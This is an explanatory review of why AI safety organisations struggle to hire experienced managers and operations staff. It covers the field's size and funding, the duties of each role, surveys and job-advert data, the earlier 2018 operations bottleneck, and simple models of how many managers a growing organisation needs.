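# The shortage of managers and operations staff in AI safety organisations

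## What AI safety organisations are and which management and operations jobs they have

An AI safety organisation is a nonprofit, company team or public body whose main work is reducing the risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as criminals using a powerful system to build weapons or developers losing control of one. Most are small and only a few years old, and researchers lead many of them. They publish research, test AI models, advise governments and train newcomers. They also need managers and operations staff to pay employees, recruit more, arrange office space and decide what people work on next. Many organisations report that managers and operations staff, especially senior ones, are harder to hire than researchers.

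### The organisations and the size of the field

METR, a research nonprofit that measures how much the newest AI models can do without help, had about 31 staff in September 2025. Redwood Research, which looks for ways to use AI models safely even when nobody can trust them, had about 10. Policy institutes work on what governments and companies should do: the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had about 40 people, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington about 20. Then there are training programmes. MATS, which pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors in Berkeley and London, had about 20 staff. Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities, ran on three employees until spring 2026, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring in the field. (Its author had worked in AI safety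 for four months at the time, and says so.)

The large AI companies have their own safety teams. About 40 people worked on technical safety at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, according to a rough outside estimate for the same month that is probably low. These teams can use the parent company's lawyers, accountants and recruiters, and a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute can rely on the civil service, but an independent nonprofit has to find this support itself.

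The best public count of the whole field, also from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400. Some of this near-tripling in three years probably reflects a longer list of organisations, and the curve that best fits the technical figures from 2010 to 2025 shows slower growth, at 21% a year. The headcounts come largely from organisations' websites, so single entries can be well off. One university centre is listed with 10 people, but someone there put the number nearer 18. The list also misses many academics and Chinese institutes, and it probably counts too many people at a few broad institutes where AI safety is only part of the work.

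AI safety organisations are typically small. Dividing 1,100 people among the roughly 110 active organisations on the list gives an average of ten, and more than half of the technical groups had five or fewer. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists a reliable count for 2026 as missing.

### Who pays, and how much more money may come

Independent organisations get most of their money from philanthropy, mainly from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gives away money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropic AI safety funding at "likely way over 50%", without showing a calculation, and adds that there are whole groups of projects Coefficient Giving does not fund. The funder has given away more than $8 billion since 2014, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO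 raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story of November 2026, but that total includes global health and animal welfare. Only 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers, and together they hand out hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker whom the review cites.

Much larger sums may come from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 at $83 each and a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. KSL reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price. The company has also committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. When employees pledge shares to charity, Anthropic adds some of its own under a scheme that about half of them have joined, according to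 Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that, at around $95 a share, $80 billion could come from the fund, $23 billion from employees and $53 billion from the company's match. It is unclear how far the founders' pledge overlaps with these sums. By 24 November the share price had slipped to $82.78, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. At that price, TechCrunch's total would be about an eighth lower.

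Far less has been donated so far. Employees donated shares in August 2026. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) reports, from a footnote in the prospectus, that Anthropic matched these donations in October with about 28 million shares, which its board valued at $2 billion. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. Some of what they do give will go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants later, so charities will not receive that money until those grants are made.

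Not all of the money is for AI safety, either. The fund's first announced commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, and charities for global health and animal welfare are seeking money from the same donors. UA.News' summary of TechCrunch's interviews points to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. This reporting doesn't include a figure for how much has reached AI safety organisations.

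AI safety organisations are planning to grow. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* says that some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the coming years on reducing the risks from AI, and mentions a nonprofit that intends to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice nonprofit that steers people towards these jobs, so it has an incentive to make them sound important. It has also interviewed people in the field about what the jobs involve, and its accounts are the most detailed available.

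### What each job consists of

Operations is the work that lets an organisation function: finance, legal matters, hiring, pay, offices, events and internal systems. The chief operating officer (COO) leads this work. A COO spends part of the week on strategy with the other senior leaders and the rest building what the strategy requires, such as a hiring process, a pay scale or a management structure. The COO decides, or helps decide, who reports to whom, how the organisation sets salaries and how much financial and reputational risk it takes. One expert 80,000 Hours interviewed compared the job to strategy consulting, except that the COO also carries out the advice. Without a COO, an organisation can keep doing research at its present size, but the director has to plan its growth on top of their other work.

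A director of operations (or head of operations; titles in the field are used loosely) keeps the existing functions running. This person manages contracts, suppliers, the office, the accounts and the staff who handle them, and decides which payroll provider to use, which tasks to give to contractors and which late invoices matter. If the post is empty, contracts sit unsigned, new staff wait for laptops and work permits, and the organisation's COO or director has to chase these things up. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that one good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. That is plausible, though the review gives no measured example.

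A chief of staff works for one person, usually the chief executive, and the job depends on what that person needs. Some chiefs of staff sit in on most meetings, run the executive's inbox and carry out decisions in all areas of the executive's work. Others take over one part of that work, such as a hiring round or public communications. In both cases, they gradually make more decisions alone as they learn how the executive would make them. Without this help, the work that only the chief executive can do stalls. One chief of staff told 80,000 Hours that leading a hiring round was valuable partly because it freed the CEO to do strategic work.

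Recruiting leads find and assess candidates. In a normal week they approach promising people, talk to staff about what a vacancy requires, and design or grade a work test (a sample of the job's tasks). They decide which candidates to pursue or reject, and good recruiting leads refer strong runners-up to other organisations. Where nobody holds the job, researchers run hiring rounds between experiments, so the rounds take longer.

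After a new employee signs their contract, the head of people handles induction, pay bands, performance reviews, leave and complaints, and helps managers who have a struggling team member. The head of people is a people leader, someone responsible for managers, pay, performance and working culture across the whole organisation. Small organisations seldom have one, so their directors set pay case by case and hear complaints, including complaints about their own conduct.

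Programme managers design and run events, workshops, publications and fellowships (funded, fixed-term programmes in which newcomers do supervised work and gain a track record). Before a programme starts, they propose a strategy and define success. While it runs, they handle applications, mentors, rooms and unexpected problems. They also judge whether to run it again. Without someone to do this work, an organisation cannot run a fellowship even if it has the money and a good idea for one.

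Research managers plan, supervise and unblock other people's research without necessarily doing any themselves. They agree goals with researchers, notice when a project is stuck, read drafts, make introductions, and help decide what to try next and what to drop. Without research managers, experienced researchers have to do this work in time they would otherwise spend on their own research. At MATS, each research manager supports about six scholars, who have estimated that this help lets them get 18% more done on average. If these estimates are right, each manager adds slightly more than one scholar's output (6 × 18% = 108%). But the estimates are guesses, because the scholars couldn't observe how much they would have done without a manager.

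Views differ on how much research background a research manager needs. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, written after a conversation with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, says that great research managers often do not need to be great researchers, and that project managers and executive coaches can do well in the role. Research managers at MATS put more weight on technical experience, and many have advanced degrees in technical subjects. Both views can be right if the job requires enough knowledge to follow the research, but less than leading it would require.

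A people manager sets goals for their direct reports, gives them feedback and is responsible for their work. This is often part of another job. For example, a senior scientist with a team of four is also a people manager. She should talk with each of them every week, and she decides who does what and how to handle work that falls short. When nobody manages people properly, able staff can spend months on the wrong thing. A research manager may have no such authority over the researchers he helps.

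### Hard and soft operations

People in the field divide operations into hard and soft. Hard operations are specialist functions such as finance, law and payroll. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says organisations can typically hire for these from outside the AI safety community. Soft operations cover programme, talent and general project work, for which employers usually want context, meaning a working knowledge of AI safety's ideas, organisations and disagreements. Context is distinct from mission alignment, which means caring about the organisation's purpose and sharing enough of its priorities to act on them. An accountant can be strongly aligned with the mission without having any context.

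Whether a job requires knowledge of AI safety depends on what its holder has to judge. Running payroll correctly does not depend on anyone's view of AI, but a recruiter must tell whether a candidate's research interests fit the organisation's plans. Budgeting can involve both kinds of work. Keeping the books is hard operations, whereas deciding how fast to spend the reserves depends on how soon the organisation expects dangerous AI systems to arrive. 80,000 Hours gives budgeting around forecasts of AI progress as an example of applied context.

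Whether an operations job requires familiarity with AI safety also depends on the organisation's size. In a small organisation almost every operations job requires some, because the person who files the receipts also answers the shared mailbox and helps choose the speakers. Larger organisations can create a finance post that requires none.

### One job at five, thirty and a hundred staff

In a hypothetical research nonprofit with five staff, the first operations hire does all the operations work except payroll, which an outside accountant runs. In one week she reimburses travel, writes a letter for a visa application, screens forty applicants and books a retreat. She and the director settle most questions over lunch.

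When the organisation has thirty staff, she is the COO, and a director of operations, a recruiter and a programme manager report to her. She no longer books retreats. She writes a pay scale, because exceptions that seemed harmless with five staff have become precedents, and a staff handbook, because thirty people ask the same questions. 80,000 Hours describes the aim as systems that can handle 10 questions or 1,000. She and the director also have to decide which researchers should lead teams.

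When the organisation has a hundred staff, she manages other managers, including a head of people and a finance director. Specialists who may know nothing about AI safety do the accounts in-house, and she has never met some of the staff. She decides on budgets, whether to open a second office and whether a department head is up to the job, relying largely on other people's reports. Hardly any independent AI safety organisations have grown this large. The largest nonprofits in the 2025 count had about 40 staff.

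### The word "generalist"

People in the field loosely call most of these staff "generalists". *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* uses the word for operations staff and for field-builders, who bring people, money and coordination into AI safety, for instance by running fellowships or advising donors. 80,000 Hours uses "senior generalists" to mean COOs, chiefs of staff, recruiters and programme managers. The word is used because the jobs overlap, and in a team of five one person does several of them.

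The objection to the label is that it hides real specialisms. Designing a pay system, assessing candidates and running a conference are separate skills, and people outside AI safety have practised each of them for twenty years, but a label defined mainly by not being research makes the skills look interchangeable. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claimed that almost no pools of experienced field-builders exist outside the AI safety community, apart from organisers in effective altruism. When a reader questioned this in the comments, the author conceded that such people exist but said they are hard to find, since their job titles probably do not contain the word "fieldbuilding". Another commenter called the claim astounding, saying that environmental, labour and religious movements have built fields for decades and have tens of thousands of people doing it. This rather supports the objection,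 because employers who searched for the skill under the names other movements use would have somewhere to look.

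## How large the shortage is and how it has been measured

An employer can be short of managers in several ways. Posts may stay empty or take many months to fill. Hundreds of people may apply, but hardly any could do the job. Or the employer may have to offer a higher salary each year to hire someone equally good. Economists usually look for rising salaries, since a shortage at one salary can disappear at a higher one.

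People have studied the shortage mainly by asking leaders whom they find hard to hire, or by counting job adverts. Nobody has published a vacancy rate for AI safety organisations, or figures on how long they take to hire. The only estimate of how many qualified people apply rests on anecdotes. The only comment on pay is from 80,000 Hours, which says that salaries in the field have risen and are often good by nonprofit standards, but gives no figures and doesn't separate operations staff from researchers.

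One weakness of asking leaders about the shortage is that, in such a small field, each may have hired for a given role only once or twice. A nonprofit with fifteen staff might look for a COO once in five years, so when its director says that COOs are hard to find, she may be describing a single search.

### What leaders and hiring managers report

The largest survey with a known sample size comes from 80,000 Hours. In 2025, Benjamin Todd and a colleague surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organisations. *Survey results* (2025), an 80,000 Hours newsletter from that September, lists four kinds of people these leaders had trouble finding: great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who already know the field. COOs and directors of operations are not on the list. The newsletter does not give percentages, the number of leaders approached, or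 the wording of the questions.

80,000 Hours later described the problem in stronger terms in its 2026 guide to careers in scaling organisations, which cites two surveys, one of its own and one by an unnamed grantmaker. According to the guide, organisations in both surveys struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts: COOs, chiefs of staff, directors of operations, and senior programme or people managers. The guide gives no sample size or date for either survey. If 80,000 Hours' own survey is the one of 38 leaders, the longer list of roles must come from answers the newsletter left out or from the grantmaker's results.

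The same guide also calls these posts the most important bottleneck to growth. But a post can be hard to fill without limiting growth. An organisation could search for a Mandarin speaker for a year and still double in size. Showing that a missing COO limits growth would require finding organisations that had money and good research candidates but could not expand, and neither survey has published such evidence.

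MATS has twice interviewed people about hiring. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a forum pseudonym), Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews for MATS, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours, with researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts. They wanted to test the common claim that AI safety lacks research leaders above all, and found it partly true, mainly for mid-sized organisations.

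They sorted staff into three types. Connectors think up new research directions. Iterators run experiments quickly. Amplifiers know enough to follow the research, but are most useful as people managers, project managers and communicators. Organisations with fewer than ten staff mostly wanted Iterators, because money was tight and the founders could do the managing. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff put Amplifiers first, and their need for them seemed to become strong at around 20 staff. Safety teams at the large AI companies put Iterators first.

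A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, objected to this last result in the comments, saying that managers were the team's most important hires at the time and that it was struggling to find any with research or engineering experience. yams replied that one manager makes room for five to ten Iterators, so a team can need managers most urgently but need fewer of them. Many interviewees had asked for about 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors. A ranking of scarce staff therefore depends on whether it measures the urgency of the next hire or the total number needed, and most write-ups don't specify which.

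The 2024 interviews are now dated, and they left out governance organisations because MATS had too little data on them. Their findings also fit awkwardly with a simple shortage. Amplifiers were in good supply in the wider job market, and organisations often hired them successfully even when the recruits knew little about AI safety, but too few were coming into the field.

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 interviews of hiring managers, research leads and funders. This time the main constraint was a lack of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations hire only people who need little of it. MATS didn't list operations staff as a main constraint, although it reported growing demand for Amplifiers. It describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and warns that few interviews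 covered governance. John Teichman, who carried out all 23 interviews, wanted to learn how programmes like MATS should prepare people for jobs. Because MATS mainly trains researchers, he had little reason to ask about vacancies in areas such as finance.

MATS's findings on managers contradict those of 80,000 Hours only slightly, because the supervisors MATS found to be scarce are people managers under another title. The two organisations differ on whether such a person needs to be a good researcher. They disagree more about the staff who handle contracts, hiring and pay, as MATS's later interviews give almost no support to the claim that these staff are in short supply.

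For its undated article *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs introductory courses on AI risk, spoke with hiring managers at organisations doing research, policy and communications. The managers wanted people who cared about the risks and could lead work independently from the start. The article's examples include an engineer, a research lead, a communications lead and a policy lead, but no operations lead.

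The interview study that dealt most directly with operations hiring was also the smallest. In spring 2026, two people trying to move into the field from business careers wrote to about 20 organisations and heard back from twelve. By publication, they had held seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written reply. Most of their contacts worked in field-building and governance. These contacts described plenty of motivated juniors but a lack of professionals with years of experience in operations, management or policy. One, who matches candidates with employers, said about half the roles they matched in a year were close to operations. But the leader of a small, established research organisation said finding such staff was not among its main problems. It had filled its last difficult operations post through a referral.

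*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes heads of operations, COOs and chiefs of staff as particularly scarce, based on five further unpublished interviews with senior operations professionals. These interviewees may be biased about the scarcity of their own profession, but they are also the people most likely to have tried to hire operations staff. For chief executives and founders, the review found anecdotes about long searches but no systematic data on whether they are scarce.

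### Hundreds of applications and zero to five qualified applicants

The one estimate of qualified applicants comes from Kairos, which supports university groups, and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace for the field in the San Francisco Bay Area. In spring 2026, they wrote that many organisations get dozens of qualified applicants for a research post, but that for other posts they often get hundreds of applications and between zero and five people who meet the core requirements.

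Kairos and Constellation base this estimate on their own hiring and on anecdotes from organisations they know. More generally, they cite two years of running training programmes and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. That is more conversations than MATS had in 2025, but the estimate is not based on a count of posts or applicants, so "often" could mean a third of searches or nearly all of them.

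The figure also depends heavily on what counts as qualified. Kairos and Constellation require strong mission alignment, meaningful knowledge of AI safety, and general competence. Suppose 300 people apply to run a fellowship, and 30 of them have run something similar at a university or a charity. If only three of the 30 have read much about AI risk, an employer that requires this knowledge has three qualified applicants, while one willing to teach the subject has 30. Kairos and Constellation accept teaching it on the job for hard operations, so their estimate is in effect about soft operations.

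In MATS's interviews a few months earlier, organisations were extremely selective about researchers because they had no time to supervise them. Dozens of applicants may meet the basic requirements for a research post, but the employer may want to hire only one or two. If employers apply a stricter standard when they describe operations applicants, the gap between operations and research posts will look wider than it is.

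Five qualified applicants would be enough to fill one post, but whether they are enough for the field depends on how many of the same people are applying everywhere, which no one has measured. Ten organisations that each attract a different five have fifty candidates for ten jobs, but if the same five people apply to all ten, at least five jobs will stay empty, even though every employer could accurately report having several qualified applicants.

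Some of the other numbers from Kairos and Constellation are rough. They estimate that the field has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other jobs. That is far more than the 1,100 people in the best public count, perhaps because they include academics and company staff whom the count missed. I would also treat "zero to five" as an informed impression that the pool is small.

### What job adverts can show

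Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, 80,000 Hours' job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security. Of these, 349 postings from 142 organisations had a leadership title, meaning one with a word such as "Chief", "Head", "Director" or "Founder".

| Skill label | Share of all 3,654 postings | Share of 349 leadership postings |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 8.6% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 33.8% |
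| Software engineering | 20.7% | 2.9% |
| Operations | 19.2% | 35.5% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | 52.4% |
| Strategy | 12.2% (since June 2024) | 27.2% |

Employers advertising for leaders evidently ask for management far more often than for research, but the exact shares are less certain. Until mid-2024 the board had no label for strategy and filed strategy jobs under operations. A rough correction lowers operations from 19.2% to about 15.2% of all postings. There is no such correction for the leadership postings, so 35.5% is probably too high for operations and 27.2% too low for strategy. Selecting leadership postings by words in their titles also includes a chief of staff with no direct reports but misses a "research lead" who supervises six people, so it understates how often employers want researchers to manage.

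Many of the postings also come from employers other than those reporting a shortage. The large AI companies posted 645, and the 53 nonprofits on an incomplete list posted 440. The most common labels on the nonprofit postings are research (46.6%), policy (30%) and outreach (21%). Only 30 of the nonprofit postings, about ten a year, combine management with operations.

Even with perfect labels, a count of postings would measure which staff employers want, not whether they can find them. A post filled in two weeks counts the same as one that stays open for a year. Research has the largest share of postings, yet Kairos and Constellation see dozens of qualified applicants for research roles. High turnover among operations staff would also produce many adverts, even if the staff who left were easy to replace. The hardest posts to fill may never appear on the board, because organisations tend to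 ask around for senior people before they advertise.

Counts of job adverts miss some gaps because the posts are officially filled. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives the example of an organisation that loses its leader and can't find another, until one of its researchers takes over out of duty.

A count of posts open on a single day is slightly more informative, since posts that take longer to fill are more likely to be open that day. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), a small project that collects data from organisations' own hiring systems, found 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Explicitly senior titles made up 46% of these roles, and 6% were open to people early in their careers. This may be because senior posts take longer to fill, or because these eight employers rarely want junior staff. The 46% includes engineers and researchers, since "Principal" counts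 as a senior title.

### The operations bottleneck of 2018

80,000 Hours has reported a shortage of operations staff before. In *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*, Todd and Duda (2018) argued that these jobs were among the most valuable in the effective altruism and existential risk communities. Some of the organisations they had in mind worked on AI risk, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

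Their main evidence was a 2017 survey of leaders of effective altruism organisations. The current version of 80,000 Hours' *Operations management* still prints the results. When leaders named the skills their own organisation needed, generalist researchers got 20 mentions, management 15, and operations 10. Administrators and office managers also got 10, as did mathematicians and statisticians. Operations got more mentions than generalist researchers only when combined with management.

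Leaders also estimated what a recent hire was worth to them in donations over three years. The median was $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one. These figures covered every kind of job, so 80,000 Hours asked a couple of managers about operations staff. One valued a good junior operations hire at $300,000 and a good senior one at $5 million. 80,000 Hours called such numbers highly approximate.

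EA Norway, a national effective altruism group, won a grant to run a camp that would bring new operations staff into these organisations. Before holding it, the organisers checked what the organisations needed. They drew up a list of twelve problems from nine interviews at eight organisations (Chung, Evjen and Ljønes, *An update on Operations Camp 2019*). In June 2019, 14 operations staff voted on the list at a workshop in San Francisco, and four more people answered online. Writing down procedures came first and keeping good staff second. Hiring was not in the top five, and the organisers dropped the camp. They still thought recruitment mattered nearly as much as before, but they considered other problems more urgent. Everyone who voted at the workshop already worked in operations, and a director with a vacant COO post might have voted differently.

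After lightly editing the article in 2020, 80,000 Hours added a note at the top explaining that the need had fallen somewhat. The article and similar efforts had made more people interested in operations, and organisations were finding it easier to hire from outside effective altruism. Several hiring rounds had succeeded, which left fewer openings and more competition for each.

In a forum discussion in January 2022, 80,000 Hours replied that the bottleneck had eased by early 2020 but might have got worse since, and that it would ideally run another survey to check. A different note in the current article says that the growth in funding in 2021 and 2022 created a need for more operations staff. Within about four years, 80,000 Hours had gone from judging the shortage severe to judging the need moderate, and back again. Publicity and outside hiring seem to have eased the shortage, and new funding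 seems to have revived it, but both changes of judgement rested largely on impressions.

### The case that the shortage is overstated or local

The best-documented dissent comes from the same 2022 discussion, in which someone who had hired operations staff for two organisations said they had never noticed a bottleneck. A hiring round in about 2018 drew 50 or more applications worth reading, including two or three from highly skilled candidates. By 2022 a round drew more than 100 applications, including about ten from such candidates. Both organisations were fully remote. The writer suspected that the employers struggling to hire were those that wanted people in San Francisco, London or Oxford and paid operations staff too little to live there.

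Others disagreed. A person who worked on hiring at what is now Coefficient Giving could easily think of ten or more organisations or projects that were struggling to find operations staff. Another, with two years in operations at an AI research centre, rated the need for each role from 0 to 10: 9 for chiefs of staff and personal assistants, 8 for managers, 7 for COOs and project managers, and 5 for juniors. The dissenter then conceded that executives might well be scarce, but said that ordinary operations staff were a separate matter. Chiefs of staff had the top rating on that informal scale three years before they appeared on 80,000 Hours' list, which makes me somewhat more inclined to believe both the ratings and the list.

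A shortage can also be real but brief. Most organisations need a new head of operations only when they grow quickly or when the old one leaves. They search desperately for a few months, then hire a friend of a colleague. The two career-changers who interviewed organisations in 2026 thought their evidence fitted this pattern about as well as it fitted a permanent, field-wide shortage. In either case, a survey in any month would find some leaders having serious difficulty hiring.

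Pay is the least explored part of the sceptical case. 80,000 Hours agreed in its operations article that salaries should rise, and quoted the head of a Cambridge research centre who was losing project managers to business because the university fixed the pay scale. If an organisation could fill its COO post by offering 30% more, the obstacle is its budget or its view of fair pay rather than a lack of candidates, and more training programmes would be an indirect remedy. No published study compares what these employers offer with what their preferred candidates earn elsewhere.

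Missing procedures may explain part of the shortage. One person interviewed in 2026 had joined a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made past decisions, and had to piece the history together from former staff. Operations staff ranked a similar problem first in 2019. An organisation like that needs more hours of operations work than it should, and loses more when someone leaves.

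Most of the evidence comes from sources that could benefit if people believe in the shortage. 80,000 Hours runs a job board and a careers service. Kairos and Constellation announced a residency for generalists in the same post as their estimate, and BlueDot ends its article by recommending its own course. The two career-changers acknowledge that they wanted the kind of jobs they were studying and had begun with the idea of creating a fellowship. MATS trains researchers and asks for donations at the end of its 2025 report. However, the report's main finding doesn't particularly favour MATS, because organisations that can't absorb more juniors have less use for a programme that trains them.

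The reports can still be accurate despite these interests, since people who place candidates for a living hear about difficult searches first. But an organisation that finds a good COO in three weeks has no reason to write about it, so the published record overrepresents failed searches. With only about 110 active organisations, the same leaders also probably answered several of these surveys and interviews, which makes agreement between the studies weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were separate.

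The best-supported claim is that growing organisations have trouble finding experienced people who can manage others and also know the field. Evidence for a general shortage of operations staff is much weaker, and even Kairos and Constellation don't claim there is one in hard operations. Nobody can yet say whether the field lacks twenty such people or two hundred.

Employers already have information that would make estimates of the shortage more precise. For each search, they know when it opened and closed, what salary they offered and how many candidates passed the work test. A large funder could ask its grantees to include this in their annual reports, for both research and operations posts, and publish the totals.

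## Why growing research organisations run short of managers

A growing organisation needs more managers as soon as its new staff arrive, but newcomers usually take years to become managers themselves. Earlier recruits are ready in time if the organisation grows slowly, but not if it doubles in a year. The few people who can already manage then have to supervise the new staff while recruiting the next ones.

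### When founders do the administration

Suppose two researchers start a nonprofit with a one-year grant. One of them registers the charity, opens a bank account and sets up payroll, because there is nobody else to do it. This is reasonable at that size, since the work takes perhaps half a day a week, which is too little for a job, and the founders could outsource some of it.

Suppose that by the time the nonprofit has six staff, administration takes the founder two days a week. She has money for one more salary and must choose between a researcher and an operations manager. A researcher would write papers that she can show to the funder, while an operations manager would mainly give her back those two days, which nobody outside the nonprofit would notice. She hires the researcher, and her administrative work increases again.

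The two career-changers who interviewed organisations in spring 2026 found much the same at early-stage organisations, where leaders covered both research and operations and put off hiring anyone from outside. This saves a salary but takes leaders' time away from the research the funder is paying for. 80,000 Hours calls the opportunity cost of leaders' time enormous.

Some of the work doesn't get done. A new organisation can run for a year without a working board, a complaints procedure or any rule about who may sign contracts, until a funder asks about them or two employees have a dispute. Other work gets done badly. At one organisation in the 2026 interviews, people with no operations background ran operations and made decisions as researchers would. The organisation then had to correct their work and train them.

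### How many managers a given headcount requires

Everyone in an organisation except the director has a manager, so an organisation with n staff has n − 1 people to supervise. If s people report directly to each manager (the manager's span of control), the organisation needs (n − 1)/s managers, rounded up and counting the director. The spans in this table are assumptions chosen to illustrate the arithmetic.

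| Staff | Managers at a span of 4 | Managers at a span of 6 | Managers at a span of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 80 | 20 | 14 | 10 |

If one manager can supervise six people, the founder of the hypothetical nonprofit can supervise everyone else until it has seven staff, including the founder. An eighth person requires a second manager. In a research organisation, this is usually a researcher, who then has less time for research.

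According to 80,000 Hours, one nonprofit plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. It would then need 14 managers instead of 7. To get them, it would have to fill about one in six of its new posts with people who can manage, or promote seven of its current staff and replace them.

A growing organisation also needs people who can manage other managers. If each person supervises at most six others, a director can supervise six managers, who can supervise 36 staff between them, for a total of 43 people. Above 43, some managers have to report to other managers. At 80 staff, six of the 13 managers below the director could report to her, and the other seven would have to be split between at least two of those six. An organisation of 40 may not employ anyone who has managed other managers before.

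Recruitment takes up the same people's time. Suppose that each successful hire takes 20 hours of reading applications, grading work tests and interviewing. Forty hires then take 800 hours, which is 114 hours, or almost three working weeks, for each of seven managers. If only three of the seven can judge a researcher's work well, those three spend nearly seven weeks each. Failed searches and replacing people who leave add to this.

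An organisation can avoid the problem by having each manager supervise more people. If each of the seven supervised 12 people instead of six, they could cover all 80 staff. This might work if the new people were experienced enough to need only an occasional conversation, but it would probably go badly if they were recent graduates.

### How fast an organisation can train its own supervisors

Organisations can also train their own managers instead of hiring them. Suppose each supervisor trains k juniors at a time, and a share p of these juniors can supervise others after T years. The number of supervisors then multiplies by 1 + pk every T years. The table shows the resulting growth rate for several assumed values of k, p and T, none of which anyone has measured in AI safety.

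| Juniors per supervisor (k) | Share who become supervisors (p) | Years of training (T) | Supervisors multiply by | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 3 | 2 | 26% |
| 4 | 50% | 3 | 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 100% | 3 | 5 | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 2 | 2 | 41% |
| 1 | 25% | 3 | 1.25 | 8% |

In the first row, each supervisor trains four juniors, one of whom can supervise after three years. The number of supervisors therefore doubles in three years, which is about 26% a year. An organisation that doubles its headcount every year becomes eight times as large in that time, so it needs eight times as many supervisors. Even if all four juniors became good supervisors, it would have only five times as many.

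These rates leave out departures. If 30% of the original supervisors leave during the three years, the first row's growth falls from 26% to 19%.

Whether 26% is enough depends on how fast the field is growing. Growth of 21% a year best fits technical headcount since 2010, and at that rate training people internally would roughly suffice. But the field appears to have nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, which is about 40% a year and too fast for internal training to keep up. On these assumptions, a field that grew steadily for a decade would have had enough supervisors, then run short when growth sped up. That would fit the operations shortage, which eased around 2020 and returned with new funding.

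An organisation can escape this limit by hiring supervisors from other AI safety organisations, but those organisations then have fewer. The field's only other source of supervisors is people from outside it.

Training time (T) has a large effect in this model. If juniors could supervise after two years instead of three, the number of supervisors would grow by 41% a year, nearly as fast as if twice as many juniors became supervisors in three. But T is also the easiest number to reduce on paper, because an organisation can give someone a team after a year whether or not they are ready. A rise in the number of managers therefore doesn't show that the supply of good ones has grown.

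### Why organisations with money turn juniors away

A junior researcher needs someone to choose a suitable problem, notice when the work is going wrong and read the drafts. Because senior researchers have little time for this, the organisations that MATS interviewed at the end of 2025 turned juniors away even when they had the money to hire them.

A mistaken hire uses up supervision that a better candidate could have had. Employers therefore relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. Some said that even a three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether someone could work independently or did well only under close supervision.

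AI tools seem to have made juniors harder to supervise. MATS's interviewees said in late 2025 that experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code written by a model, but junior engineers often accept it, and somebody has to rewrite it later. Better models may since have reduced the problem. The interviewees also turned juniors away because they expected to need fewer of them for technical work within two to five years. Some larger organisations had people free to supervise juniors, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

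Turning juniors away makes sense for an organisation with a deadline in six months, but if every organisation does it, few people learn to supervise. In the table, cutting the number of juniors per supervisor from four to one reduces growth from 26% to 8% a year. Hiring one excellent person who is certain to become a supervisor works as well as training four people and getting one supervisor, but somebody had to train that excellent person, and the organisation that did may have lost them.

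The shortage of operations staff has a similar cause. 80,000 Hours writes that many staff feel so pressed by urgent problems that they hesitate to spend time teaching newcomers about AI safety. Employers then ask for people who already know the field, which shrinks the pool of candidates and keeps existing staff overworked. Some organisations have begun to include reading groups, conferences and internal mentoring in the first weeks of a job. A reading group with five new people takes hardly more of a senior colleague's time than a group with two, so such training should be easier to expand than research supervision.

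### What an organisation loses when someone leaves

In a small team, much of the administrative knowledge exists only in one person's memory, such as when each grant report is due, which supplier needs chasing and why one researcher has an unusual contract. When that person leaves, their successor has to find out by asking former colleagues. One newcomer described in the 2026 interviews had to do this at a six-year-old organisation.

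Her successor will take longer to become useful. Suppose people stay in the post for two years on average, and a new person needs one month to take over with good records and three months without them. The organisation loses a twenty-fourth of the post's working time in the first case and an eighth in the second. These numbers are again illustrative, and they leave out the hours that colleagues, including the busiest managers, spend answering questions.

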